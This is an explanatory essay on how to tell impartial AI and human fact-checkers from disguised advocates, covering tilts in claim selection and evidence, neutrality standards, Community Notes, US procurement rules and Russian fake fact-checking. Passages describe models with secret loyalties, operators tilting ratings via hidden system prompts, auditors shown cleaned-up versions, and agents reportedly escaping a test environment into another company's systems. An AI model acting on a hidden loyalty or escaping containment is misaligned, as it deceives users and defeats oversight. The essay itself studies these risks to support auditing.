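# How to tell impartial AI evaluators from disguised advocates

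## What is a disguised advocate, and where can its tilt lie?

An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI system that judges claims, arguments or answers on someone else's behalf. Fact-checkers and examiners do this work, and increasingly so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. Many people also want chatbots to judge claims. In a June 2026 poll described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, 43% of voters who had used, or might use, AI for political information said they would use it to check facts.

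As an invented example, a website covers a race for Congress between two candidates, Adams and Baker. It collects factual claims from their speeches and adverts, and a language model rates each one "true" or "false" with a few sentences of explanation. The site's banner reads "nonpartisan". Real services already do parts of this. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has human staff rate politicians' claims. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answers users who ask whether a post is true, typically within seconds (Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026).

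A voter who reads the banner cannot tell what sort of enterprise is behind it. The site may be an impartial evaluator, which treats comparable claims from Adams and Baker alike. It will still make mistakes, but they fall on both candidates at about the same rate. What it lacks is a tilt: a systematic difference in how an evaluator treats comparable material from different sides. (What counts as comparable depends on the standard of neutrality one adopts, and people disagree about that.)

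An open advocate has a tilt and admits it. If Adams's campaign ran the site under Adams's name, readers could discount its verdicts as they would an advert. Some AI products are open advocates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* covers tests of seven chatbots, two of them overtly political.

An evaluator can also be biased by accident, as human fact-checkers can be. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) looked at rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections and found that fact-checkers had covered every narrative about improbable results, but comparatively few about voter suppression. It attributes this to fact-checkers preferring claims they can easily falsify to first-person accounts. Since left and right spread different kinds of story, this preference can unintentionally make coverage lopsided.

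A disguised advocate is an evaluator that presents itself as impartial but that someone has built or tuned to favour one side. In the example, someone who controls the site wants Adams to win and has set the site up to help, while keeping the banner. Adams is the beneficiary, and the false appearance of impartiality is called counterfeit neutrality. Human organisations can be disguised advocates too, and the Russian-backed Global Fact-Checking Network may be a recent example.

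| Kind of evaluator | Tilt | Someone intended the tilt | Presented as impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial evaluator | No | No | Yes, truthfully |
| Open advocate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluator biased by accident | Yes | No | Yes, mistakenly |
| Disguised advocate | Yes | Yes | Yes, deceptively |

To call a site a disguised advocate is to claim that its verdicts tilt, that someone intended the tilt, and that the site falsely claims to be impartial. The verdicts directly show only the tilt. Two sites could publish identical verdicts, one because its model picked up a tilt from its training text and the other because its operator instructed its model to judge Adams leniently. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which studies propaganda using mathematical models of how beliefs spread, makes the similar point that journalists who try to be "fair" in covering disputed science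 can unwittingly reproduce the effects of an active propagandist.

The pattern of verdicts may still be some evidence of intention. If the site defended Adams's position on tariffs, then defended the opposite position after Adams switched to it, it would be hard to believe the tilt was an accident. But an investigator normally needs instructions, training records, messages or payments to establish intention. These are part of an evaluator's provenance, which is the evidence of who made, changed, funds and runs it and which sources it used. To establish deception, the investigator has to compare the banner with what the people responsible knew.

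In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which recounts the episode, leaves open whether it was deliberate, and the behaviour alone could not settle that. The paper says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally oriented it towards a specific actor's interests and operators, auditors and users do not know. This is close to disguised advocacy, though a model can have a secret loyalty without claiming to be impartial. The campaign site's operator may therefore be among the deceived, if whoever supplied the model tuned it for Adams. When a developer documents a loyalty openly, by contrast, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a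 Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to handle the problem.

### Where a tilt can lie

Before giving a verdict, an evaluator has to choose a claim, gather evidence, decide how much is enough, and word the result. A tilt can enter at any of these steps. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checking organisations, sets out rules relevant to each step.

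**An evaluator can tilt its results by choosing which claims to check.** Suppose two candidates, Adams and Baker, each make 100 checkable claims, and 30 of each candidate's claims are false. A fact-checking site checks all 30 of Baker's false claims, 10 of Baker's true ones, and none of Adams's. It gets every verdict right. Baker's page now shows 75% of the checked claims as false, and Adams's page is empty. An auditor who rechecked every published verdict would give the site a perfect score, because the tilt comes entirely from which claims the site checked.

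No fact-checker can check everything, so each needs a rule for choosing claims. According to Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013), PolitiFact favours claims that are significant, likely to spread, and likely to make a typical person wonder whether they are true. Rules like this have large effects on the totals. Wack and Warren report that "True" and "Mostly True" verdicts make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those of Snopes, another fact-checking site. When X users chose what to ask about, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, among those on which it gave a true or false verdict. The claims and judges differ, so the gap does not measure anyone's bias. But readers can infer little about a candidate's honesty from a tally of "false" ratings unless they know how the claims were chosen.

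Lopsided selection does not prove favouritism either. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports that the false statements US fact-checkers pick are disproportionately pro-Republican, while the true statements they pick are more often pro-Democrat. It adds that the right may simply produce more viral misinformation. Deciding between the two explanations would require a sample of the claims that fact-checkers could have chosen but did not.

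**Which evidence is admitted.** A model can reason soundly from slanted evidence. In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. The chatbot put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that looks like a local newspaper but had published 16 stories, all about McCann (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Huo could not find out who runs the site. Nothing in the story suggests that OpenAI meant to favour McCann; the disguised advocate was the website, and the chatbot passed on its material.

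The practice seems to be common. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sources and so has an interest in the subject. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one identified such a site as partisan. Respectable sources can lean as well. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a fact-checking study in which nearly 99% of the cited sources counted as generally credible, but the mix skewed to the left. The researchers could not tell whether the models, their search tools or the supply of news caused the skew.

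Readers can detect a slanted selection of evidence only if they can see the evidence, so the IFCN code requires enough detail about sources for readers to repeat the work. Grok often doesn't provide this detail. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

**A tilt can lie in how much proof each side must give.** Adams and Baker both say that crime fell in the county they used to run, and both have only partial figures. The model behind the site puts each claim at 70% likely to be true. If the site requires 60% confidence to mark Adams's claim "true" but 80% to mark Baker's "true", only Adams gets that rating, though the evidence is equal. In effect, the site accepts Adams's claims unless someone refutes them but requires proof of Baker's. Either rule is defensible on its own. PolitiFact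 openly puts the burden of proof on the speaker, Adair explains, and that is fair as long as it does so for every speaker. The explanation under each verdict would also look reasonable ("the available figures support this"; "the available figures are incomplete"), so a voter would have to compare the two to notice the tilt.

**Tilt can lie in how the verdict is worded.** On PolitiFact's six-step scale, a "Half True" statement is partly accurate but omits "important details", while a "Mostly False" one has some truth in it but ignores "critical facts". Many campaign claims could fit either rating. A site that gave Adams the milder rating in such cases and Baker the harsher one would rarely publish a rating that anyone could prove wrong. The site could also tilt its explanations, writing that Adams "rounded up" but Baker "inflated the figure by 4%" when both made the same kind of error. *JANUS*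 (2026), a test of how language models distort while keeping to the facts, draws on older research showing that true statements can mislead through emphasis, the order of arguments, and how precisely a writer gives a number. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the strengths of its connections, known as weights, whenever it predicts badly. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of answering. In post-training, developers shape how it answers by training it further on chosen examples,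 or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. A model's political habits, such as when it declines to take a side, depend partly on those examples and preferences.

To turn a model into a service, the operator writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users often never see. The operator may also add other parts, such as a web search and a filter. The campaign site's operator might use the prompt to request a one-word rating and two sources. Adding a sentence that requests special care with Baker's economic claims could change the ratings without changing the model's weights. The operator may not have built the model, since many firms build their products on another firm's system. Responsibility for a tilt can therefore lie with the developer, the operator or the publishers whose pages the search returns.

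An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, including other models' answers. Developers use AI judges because they can get through far more answers than human graders can. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a judge usually receives the original question, one or more answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. It may score a single answer, pick the better of two, or rank a set. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". If the campaign site used a judge to approve its draft verdicts, whoever wrote the criteria would set the standard of proof, and whoever wrote the reference answers would choose the evidence. A judge's ratings can shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, so an odd result does not prove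 favouritism.

### What users, auditors and other models can see

Someone with black-box access can question a system and read its answers. White-box access exposes the internals, meaning the weights and the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works on a particular text). Definitions of "grey-box" access, which lies between the two, vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to system prompts, logs and the documents a system retrieves, without the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the internals. The difference matters for the campaign site because an auditor who received the model but not the operator's system prompt would be examining a different product from the one voters use.

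Ordinary users have black-box access, usually one conversation at a time. They can follow the links, rephrase their questions and report what looks wrong, but they cannot see the system prompt or other people's answers. Academics and civil-society groups also mostly work from outside, but they can send thousands of test questions and count the results. *Expanding External Access* warns that even then, no sample of questions can efficiently cover everything a user might type, so finding no problems justifies only limited confidence.

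Professional auditors can in principle see more. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, assign grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, grey- or white-box access to regulators, and full white-box access only to a company's own teams. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get, and it is often only black-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

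Goyal and colleagues also measured how much deeper access helps auditors. They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network trained to examine another model, and varied its access to the model's internals, its number of queries and its size. When the probe estimated how differently simple classifiers treated two groups of people, more queries and a bigger probe helped more than access to the internals. But that access was decisive in a task where the probe had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of internal access made the crucial difference. None of these tasks involved political verdicts, but by analogy, an outsider who can ask enough questions has a fair chance of measuring the campaign site's tilt and a much poorer chance of catching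 an operator who shows auditors a cleaned-up version.

Other AI models can take either position. A probe reads a model's internals, if the owner allows it. An AI judge normally sees only the text in its prompt, so it sees the site as a user does, but it can compare ten thousand verdicts on Adams and Baker overnight. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the problem of who audits the auditor. If the judge and the site run on the same underlying model, they may well share a tilt, and the judge will then mark the slanted verdicts as fair.

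## By what standard can an evaluator be called neutral?

Suppose the campaign site marks twice as many of Adams's claims false as Baker's. Adams's supporters call the site biased because they want equal verdicts for both sides. Baker's supporters reply that Adams makes more false claims, and they want the site to be equally accurate about both. Other people would ask whether the site helps both sides equally well, or whether people on both sides accept its work as fair. An evaluator can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so an accusation of bias is hard to assess until the accuser names a standard.

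### Equal verdicts and equal errors

Anyone can check for equal verdicts by counting them, without first settling which claims are true, but the standard only makes sense if the two sides are equally truthful. Suppose Adams and Baker each make 100 claims, and 40 of Adams's and 20 of Baker's are false. An evaluator that makes no mistakes would flag exactly those claims. If its operator, hoping to look balanced, makes it flag 30 for each, it will miss at least 10 of Adams's false claims. It will also flag at least 10 of Baker's true claims, because only 20 of Baker's claims are false. The quota forces at least 20 mistakes, and those 20 all help Adams.

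An auditor could instead compare the evaluator's mistakes about each candidate, but would need to count the false claims it passes separately from the true claims it flags. At best, the evaluator with the quota makes 10 mistakes per 100 claims about each candidate, so comparing overall error rates would show 10% on both sides and no tilt. Yet it passes 25% of Adams's false claims (10 of 40) and none of Baker's, and it wrongly flags 12.5% of Baker's true claims (10 of 80) and none of Adams's.

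Matching both of these rates still leaves something to complain about. Say a second evaluator misses 10% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whoever makes them:

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it flags | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| True claims it flags | 3 of 60 | 4 of 80 |
| Total flags | 39 | 22 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 8% | 18% |

Baker's supporters can point out that a "false" rating is more than twice as likely to be wrong on one of Baker's claims as on one of Adams's. This is because Baker makes more true claims, which the evaluator can wrongly flag, and fewer false ones for it to catch. When two sides differ in honesty, no evaluator can have the same two error rates for both sides and also be equally reliable when it flags their claims, unless it never flags a true claim. The two error rates are the best measure of tilt because they compare like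 with like. In this case, a true claim is equally likely to be wrongly flagged whether Adams or Baker makes it.

Measuring error rates requires knowing which claims are false. An auditor who relies on fact-checkers with the same bias as the site will find nothing wrong. Error rates also can't reveal a slanted choice of claims, and they don't apply to questions without a correct answer, such as whether Adams's tax plan is fair.

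### Equal quality of help

Often a user wants help with an argument and no verdict at all. If the campaign site's model writes a lively speech for Adams's tariff plan and a grudging one for Baker's, it has a tilt, even if neither speech contains an error. An auditor can look for this with a paired-prompt test, which makes the same request for two opposed positions and compares the answers. (Anthropic and OpenAI have each developed their own measures of political even-handedness.)

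*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader standard, "uniform neutrality", which requires a system to respond in much the same way whoever the user is and whatever the politics of the topic. Such a system would tell people in both liberal and conservative states where to register to vote, and it would express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. Any single answer could still be biased, since the system might praise both presidents excessively.

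Equal help is harder to apply as a standard when one side has better evidence. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, and that a system that strives for neutrality may then have to include misinformation. Suppose three good studies support Baker's position on policing and none supports Adams's. A model could make the two cases equally convincing only by overstating Adams's evidence or leaving out some of Baker's. An auditor can partly avoid the problem by grading the model's effort instead, such as whether it agreed to help, how much detail it gave and how heavily it hedged. Equal help is therefore a reasonable standard for speeches and debate notes, but a poor one for verdicts on facts.

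### Approval by people on both sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025), a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, seeks a standard for controversial questions that engineers can measure. He first considers whether a neutral AI should leave people's opinions unchanged. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray doesn't count this as proof of bias, because good arguments ought to persuade. Training a model to have no effect on votes would give it an incentive to hide evidence from users, or even lie to them, to keep them from changing their minds. He also rejects "objectivity" as a goal, because a writer who sticks to facts must still decide which ones matter.

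His own proposal comes from Wikipedia. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors try to write an article on a dispute so that all the major participants will agree that it presents their views accurately, and as completely as the context permits. They needn't agree with each other. The policy treats this as an empirical matter, and Stray turns it into a measurement, which he calls maximum equal approval:

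1. Identify the sides in the dispute.
2. Write several possible answers to the question.
3. Ask people on each side whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others. They don't have to like the answer or prefer it to one that argues their case.
4. Keep the answers that each side approves at the same rate.
5. Choose the one with the highest rate.

Stray's formal definition of neutrality requires an answer to have the same percentage of approval on each side. He also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. If one answer to a question about gun control has approval from 80% of one side and 20% of the other, a second from 30% of each, and a third from 55% of each, the third is the neutral answer. A fourth answer with 60% and 70% approval would be harder to classify. The formal definition would exclude it because the percentages differ,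 but it could qualify under his description of the goal because both sides approve of it more than the third.

Surveying people about every answer would be impossible, so Stray suggests training a model to predict how each side would respond and using its predictions to tune a chatbot. His post reports no surveys. To illustrate the idea, he had a small language model answer three times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and one set out arguments for each. He expects the last to come closest to maximum equal approval, but allows that even the best possible answer might satisfy only 20% of each side. On heated topics, people tend to see careful, balanced coverage as hostile to them, a well-replicated finding called the hostile media effect.

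The hardest step is the first, choosing which sides to include. The sides vary with the topic and often don't match the division between liberals and conservatives. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks it practical to consider perhaps only three to five groups. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so whoever chooses the groups has a lot of power. If the site's operator split Adams's supporters into three groups and left Baker's as one, an answer would have to satisfy three versions of Adams's position and only one of Baker's. Stray also warns that an adversary could make a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in a model's training data.

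It is also unclear when an AI should present the case for a fringe view. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for an AI to hedge every mention of a round earth. But if the user believes the earth is flat, he would include the best arguments for that view, hoping that the arguments against it will prove stronger.

Approval also doesn't measure truth, since Adams's supporters might reject any page that lists 40 false claims by Adams, however well the site documents them. Stray replies that if participants value accuracy, they will withhold approval from answers that omit important evidence or reason badly, but that condition is doubtful in an election. His standard seems best suited to summaries of disputes about values and interpretation, which we can't judge by error rates.

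### How Community Notes looks for agreement

The social network X already runs a large system on a related principle. In Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to misleading or disputed posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". *Community Notes by X* explains that the system converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply published the notes with the highest averages, whichever political camp supplied more raters would control the results. Its algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach called bridging. It does so by predicting the rating that each user will give each note:

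predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user · f_note

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_user is the leniency of this particular rater.
- f_user and f_note are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_note is the helpfulness of the note that the other terms don't explain.

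The algorithm has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts with rough values for all these numbers and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the real ratings. It also penalises large values, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) lists a penalty of 0.15 for the two i terms and 0.03 for the f terms. Because viewpoint carries the lower penalty, the algorithm uses it to explain the ratings wherever it can, and i_note accounts only for what is left.

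A simplified example shows why i_note is the term that matters. One camp of raters is at +1 on the scale and the other at −1, everyone has average leniency (i_user = 0), μ is 0.3, and the penalties are ignored. Everyone in the first camp rates note X helpful and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful, so the fitted values are i_note = 0.2 and f_note = 0.5, which predict 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Note Y averages 0.9 in the first camp and 0.7 in the second, which gives i_note = 0.5 and f_note = 0.1.

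If 90 of every 100 raters come from the first camp, the partisan note X beats note Y on a simple average, 0.90 to 0.88, but loses on i_note, 0.2 to 0.5. The viewpoint term accounts for the first camp's enthusiasm for X, so that enthusiasm doesn't help X get published.

X labels a note "helpful" and shows it to the public when its i_note is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026), which reran the core scorer of X's open-source code, reports these thresholds. *Two Fault Lines* (September 2026) also describes i_note as the term that the publication rule uses. Outsiders can check that X follows its own rule because it publishes both the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) did so, and 99.7% of the statuses it calculated matched the ones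 X had assigned. Meta's version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads is modelled on X's programme and also uses a bridging algorithm, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

The method avoids part of Stray's difficulty because it infers the sides from the ratings, so no editor has to name them. But X still places each rater and note along a single dimension, to avoid reading patterns into noise. The algorithm can therefore represent only one main line of disagreement, and it will miss disputes that divide people along another. *Two Fault Lines* adds that X expects to use more dimensions as its data grow.

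Bridging can also keep an accurate note hidden because one camp dislikes it. *Community Notes* cites early research suggesting that notes with "helpful" status tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. But if supporters of Adams refuse to accept corrections and supporters of Baker accept them, readers will see more corrections of Baker, even if Adams makes twice as many false claims.

### Can any evaluator be fully neutral?

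Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that the idea defeats itself because it already rests on values such as tolerance and civility. In their view, moderate views aren't neutral either, because they are also political positions, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody could confirm that a system had achieved neutrality, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know its makers' intentions.

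Technical obstacles make neutrality difficult. Training data and human feedback carry people's biases into a model. Its answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer.

Even so, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree.

| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
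|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users go without information, and refusing only one side creates a tilt |
| Avoidance | The system gives related facts without answering | A fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
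| Uniform neutrality | The system treats users and topics alike | It can't tailor answers to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | The biases can sway even users who know of them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | Users may be confused, and unsafe systems may spread |

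Some of these kinds of neutrality would be strange choices for an evaluator. A fact-checker with reflective neutrality would tell Adams's supporters that Adams was right and tell Baker's supporters the opposite. Most people would call that sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it thinks the user wants. Uniform neutrality does best in the paper's own comparison, where it does well on usefulness, safety, clarity and fairness and falls short only on users' control.

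Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques four language models of the time used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of answers. On questions about universal human rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer rather than several viewpoints, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several 68.8% of the time. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of a small sample.

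The philosophical argument is persuasive about opinions. It is weaker against a comparison of error rates, because whether crime fell in Adams's county doesn't depend on where the political centre lies. It also doesn't excuse a disguised advocate, since an operator who can't achieve perfect neutrality can still be honest about the evaluator's bias.

### How the US government defines neutral AI

The US government has written a definition of neutrality into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological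 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results.

This rule for developers is aimed more at hidden intentions than at slant, and it comes close to banning the sale of disguised advocates to the government. A company that openly describes its model's slant could satisfy it, and so could one whose model picked up a slant by accident.

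Later guidance moved towards measuring what models do. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* restated the principles without the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and required them to collect basic documentation from vendors and give staff a way to report violations. For some uses, agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired prompts on political topics.

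The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to contracting officers, goes further. Under its contract clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. That covers accidental as well as deliberate bias. But the clause doesn't specify a standard of comparison. If an accurate fact-checker flagged Adams 40 times and Baker 20 times, an official who counted flags could conclude that it disfavours Adams's party, while an official who compared error rates would find no fault.

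The principles are still in force, though agencies now apply them differently. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20, 2026 describes compliance as mandatory and provides contract templates that officials can adapt. The Office of Management and Budget's memo will expire in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

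The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has retreated somewhat. Its new clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a temporary departure from its regulations. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

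Supporters of the rules argue that ideology makes models less accurate. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another model that declined to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth making a similar case against ideological "tuning" in military AI. These complaints are fair, and the standards already described cover them. The Viking pictures were inaccurate, and the uneven refusals would fail a swap test, which changes only the side or group named and checks whether the response changes.

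Critics doubt that the government's idea of neutrality is neutral. In *The False Neutrality of Trump's 'Woke-Free' AI Plan*, Davis Canty (2025) argues that an algorithm told to ignore race and gender will reproduce existing discrimination and present it as truth. The argument is strongest for systems that learn from past decisions about people, such as loan approvals, because the records may reflect discrimination. It applies less to checking whether a politician quoted a statistic correctly.

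Companies have a more practical objection. A trade group told the GSA that contractors who only supply or run someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute questioned what "objectivity" would mean when a military model assesses an adversary's intentions.

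The vaguest term in the GSA's clause is "ideological content", and the official who interprets it will work for an administration that has its own ideology. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase as a pretext for rejecting vendors over content they dislike. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agrees that an agency could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, but considers the final text less open to such abuse than the earlier drafts.

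## How have states imitated fact-checkers?

Readers who would discount a claim from a government spokesman may accept it from an organisation that seems to have investigated it. Russia has gone furthest in exploiting this, first with an anonymous Telegram channel and later with an international association that has its own code of ethics. The writers were mostly human, but the cases are useful for thinking about AI evaluators because investigators eventually learned a lot about who was behind the verdicts.

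### War on Fakes

War on Fakes appeared on Telegram on February 23, 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It called itself "objective" and "unbiased" and didn't name its writers, according to The Moscow Times' *Fake Fact Checks Seek to Obscure Russian Role in War* (2023). By May 2022 it had more than 700,000 subscribers, at least eight Telegram channels and websites in six languages, according to *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*, an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council.

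The channel copied the look of real fact-checks, setting a "fake" beside the "truth" and marking up satellite images. DFRLab found that it and similar Russian outlets mixed some accurate checks with false debunkings of real news. They also debunked "Ukrainian disinformation" that Ukraine had never spread. In this tactic, a propagandist attributes an obviously fake video to Ukraine and then exposes it as fake. The verdict is correct but the attribution is false, so an auditor who checked only the verdicts would find no error. Slate's *Russia's Diabolical New Approach to Spreading Misinformation* calls this "false flag fact-checking" and describes it as harder to dispel than an ordinary false verdict.

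Russia's defence ministry re-shared posts from the War on Fakes channel dozens of times, and Russian embassy accounts shared its material hundreds of times. Because the channel claimed to be apolitical, officials could cite it as an independent source. But sharing its posts doesn't prove that the state controlled it, and in 2022 DFRLab said it could not yet prove that all these outlets belonged to one state strategy.

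*Fact-Checkers on the Fringe* (Montaña-Niño, Vziatysheva and colleagues, 2024) recounts how journalists later connected the War on Fakes channel to a government-controlled organisation. In 2023 the European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog, a Russian nonprofit with close ties to the Kremlin, for spreading disinformation and operating War on Fakes, according to Deutsche Welle's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025). The channel's slant was plain within months of its launch, but establishing who was responsible took about a year.

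### The Global Fact-Checking Network

On November 20, 2024, ANO Dialog and the state news agency TASS announced the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) at a forum in Moscow. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, presented its website the following April. Its abbreviation differs by one letter from that of the IFCN, which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, founded in 2015. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the words are generic, but the GFCN's founders knew the field and had ruled out working with the existing networks.

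The European Alliance of News Agencies suspended TASS, one of GFCN's two founders, in 2022 for "not being able to provide unbiased news", according to *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, an article from EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers. The article adds that the United States has sanctioned the other founder, ANO Dialog. Res Publica's *Fake fact-checking* (2025), which reprints an article from the EU's counter-disinformation service, identifies a GFCN department head, Timofey Vasiliev, as the person behind the earlier project, War on Fakes. It also says that GFCN's director, Vladimir Tabak, who also runs ANO Dialog, is under sanctions.

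GFCN, unlike War on Fakes, is open about who founded it. The Russian Embassy in Nepal's *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking* names the founding organisations and invites fact-checkers to apply, using an email address at Dialog's domain. GFCN still looks like a disguised advocate because it claims to be impartial. Its *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) describes its work as "objective and unbiased verification" and rejects information based on "the political interests of individual parties". Yet at the launch Tabak said the aim was to unite fact-checkers "who share our views and values", and Zakharova said the network would help Russia "counter destructive Western actions".

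Such statements are unusually direct evidence of intent. Tabak may sincerely believe that Western fact-checkers are the biased ones, as Zakharova says. But an organisation that recruits people for their political views can't expect them to be neutral about those views.

### What reviewers found in GFCN's articles

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, analysed 39 GFCN articles in June 2025. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* that at least 15 of them mainly promoted the network and its members, for example by publicising their appearances at Russian forums.

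Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Lupa, did a larger count, sorting the 60 items in GFCN's publications section as of August 22, 2025. Only 19 were fact-checks. Another 20 concerned GFCN's own initiatives and reports, 16 analysed disinformation and the media, and 5 dealt with AI and checking technology. Seventeen items attacked the European Union. The next most frequent subjects were the United States, with eight, and Romania, with five. The items also contained at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms.

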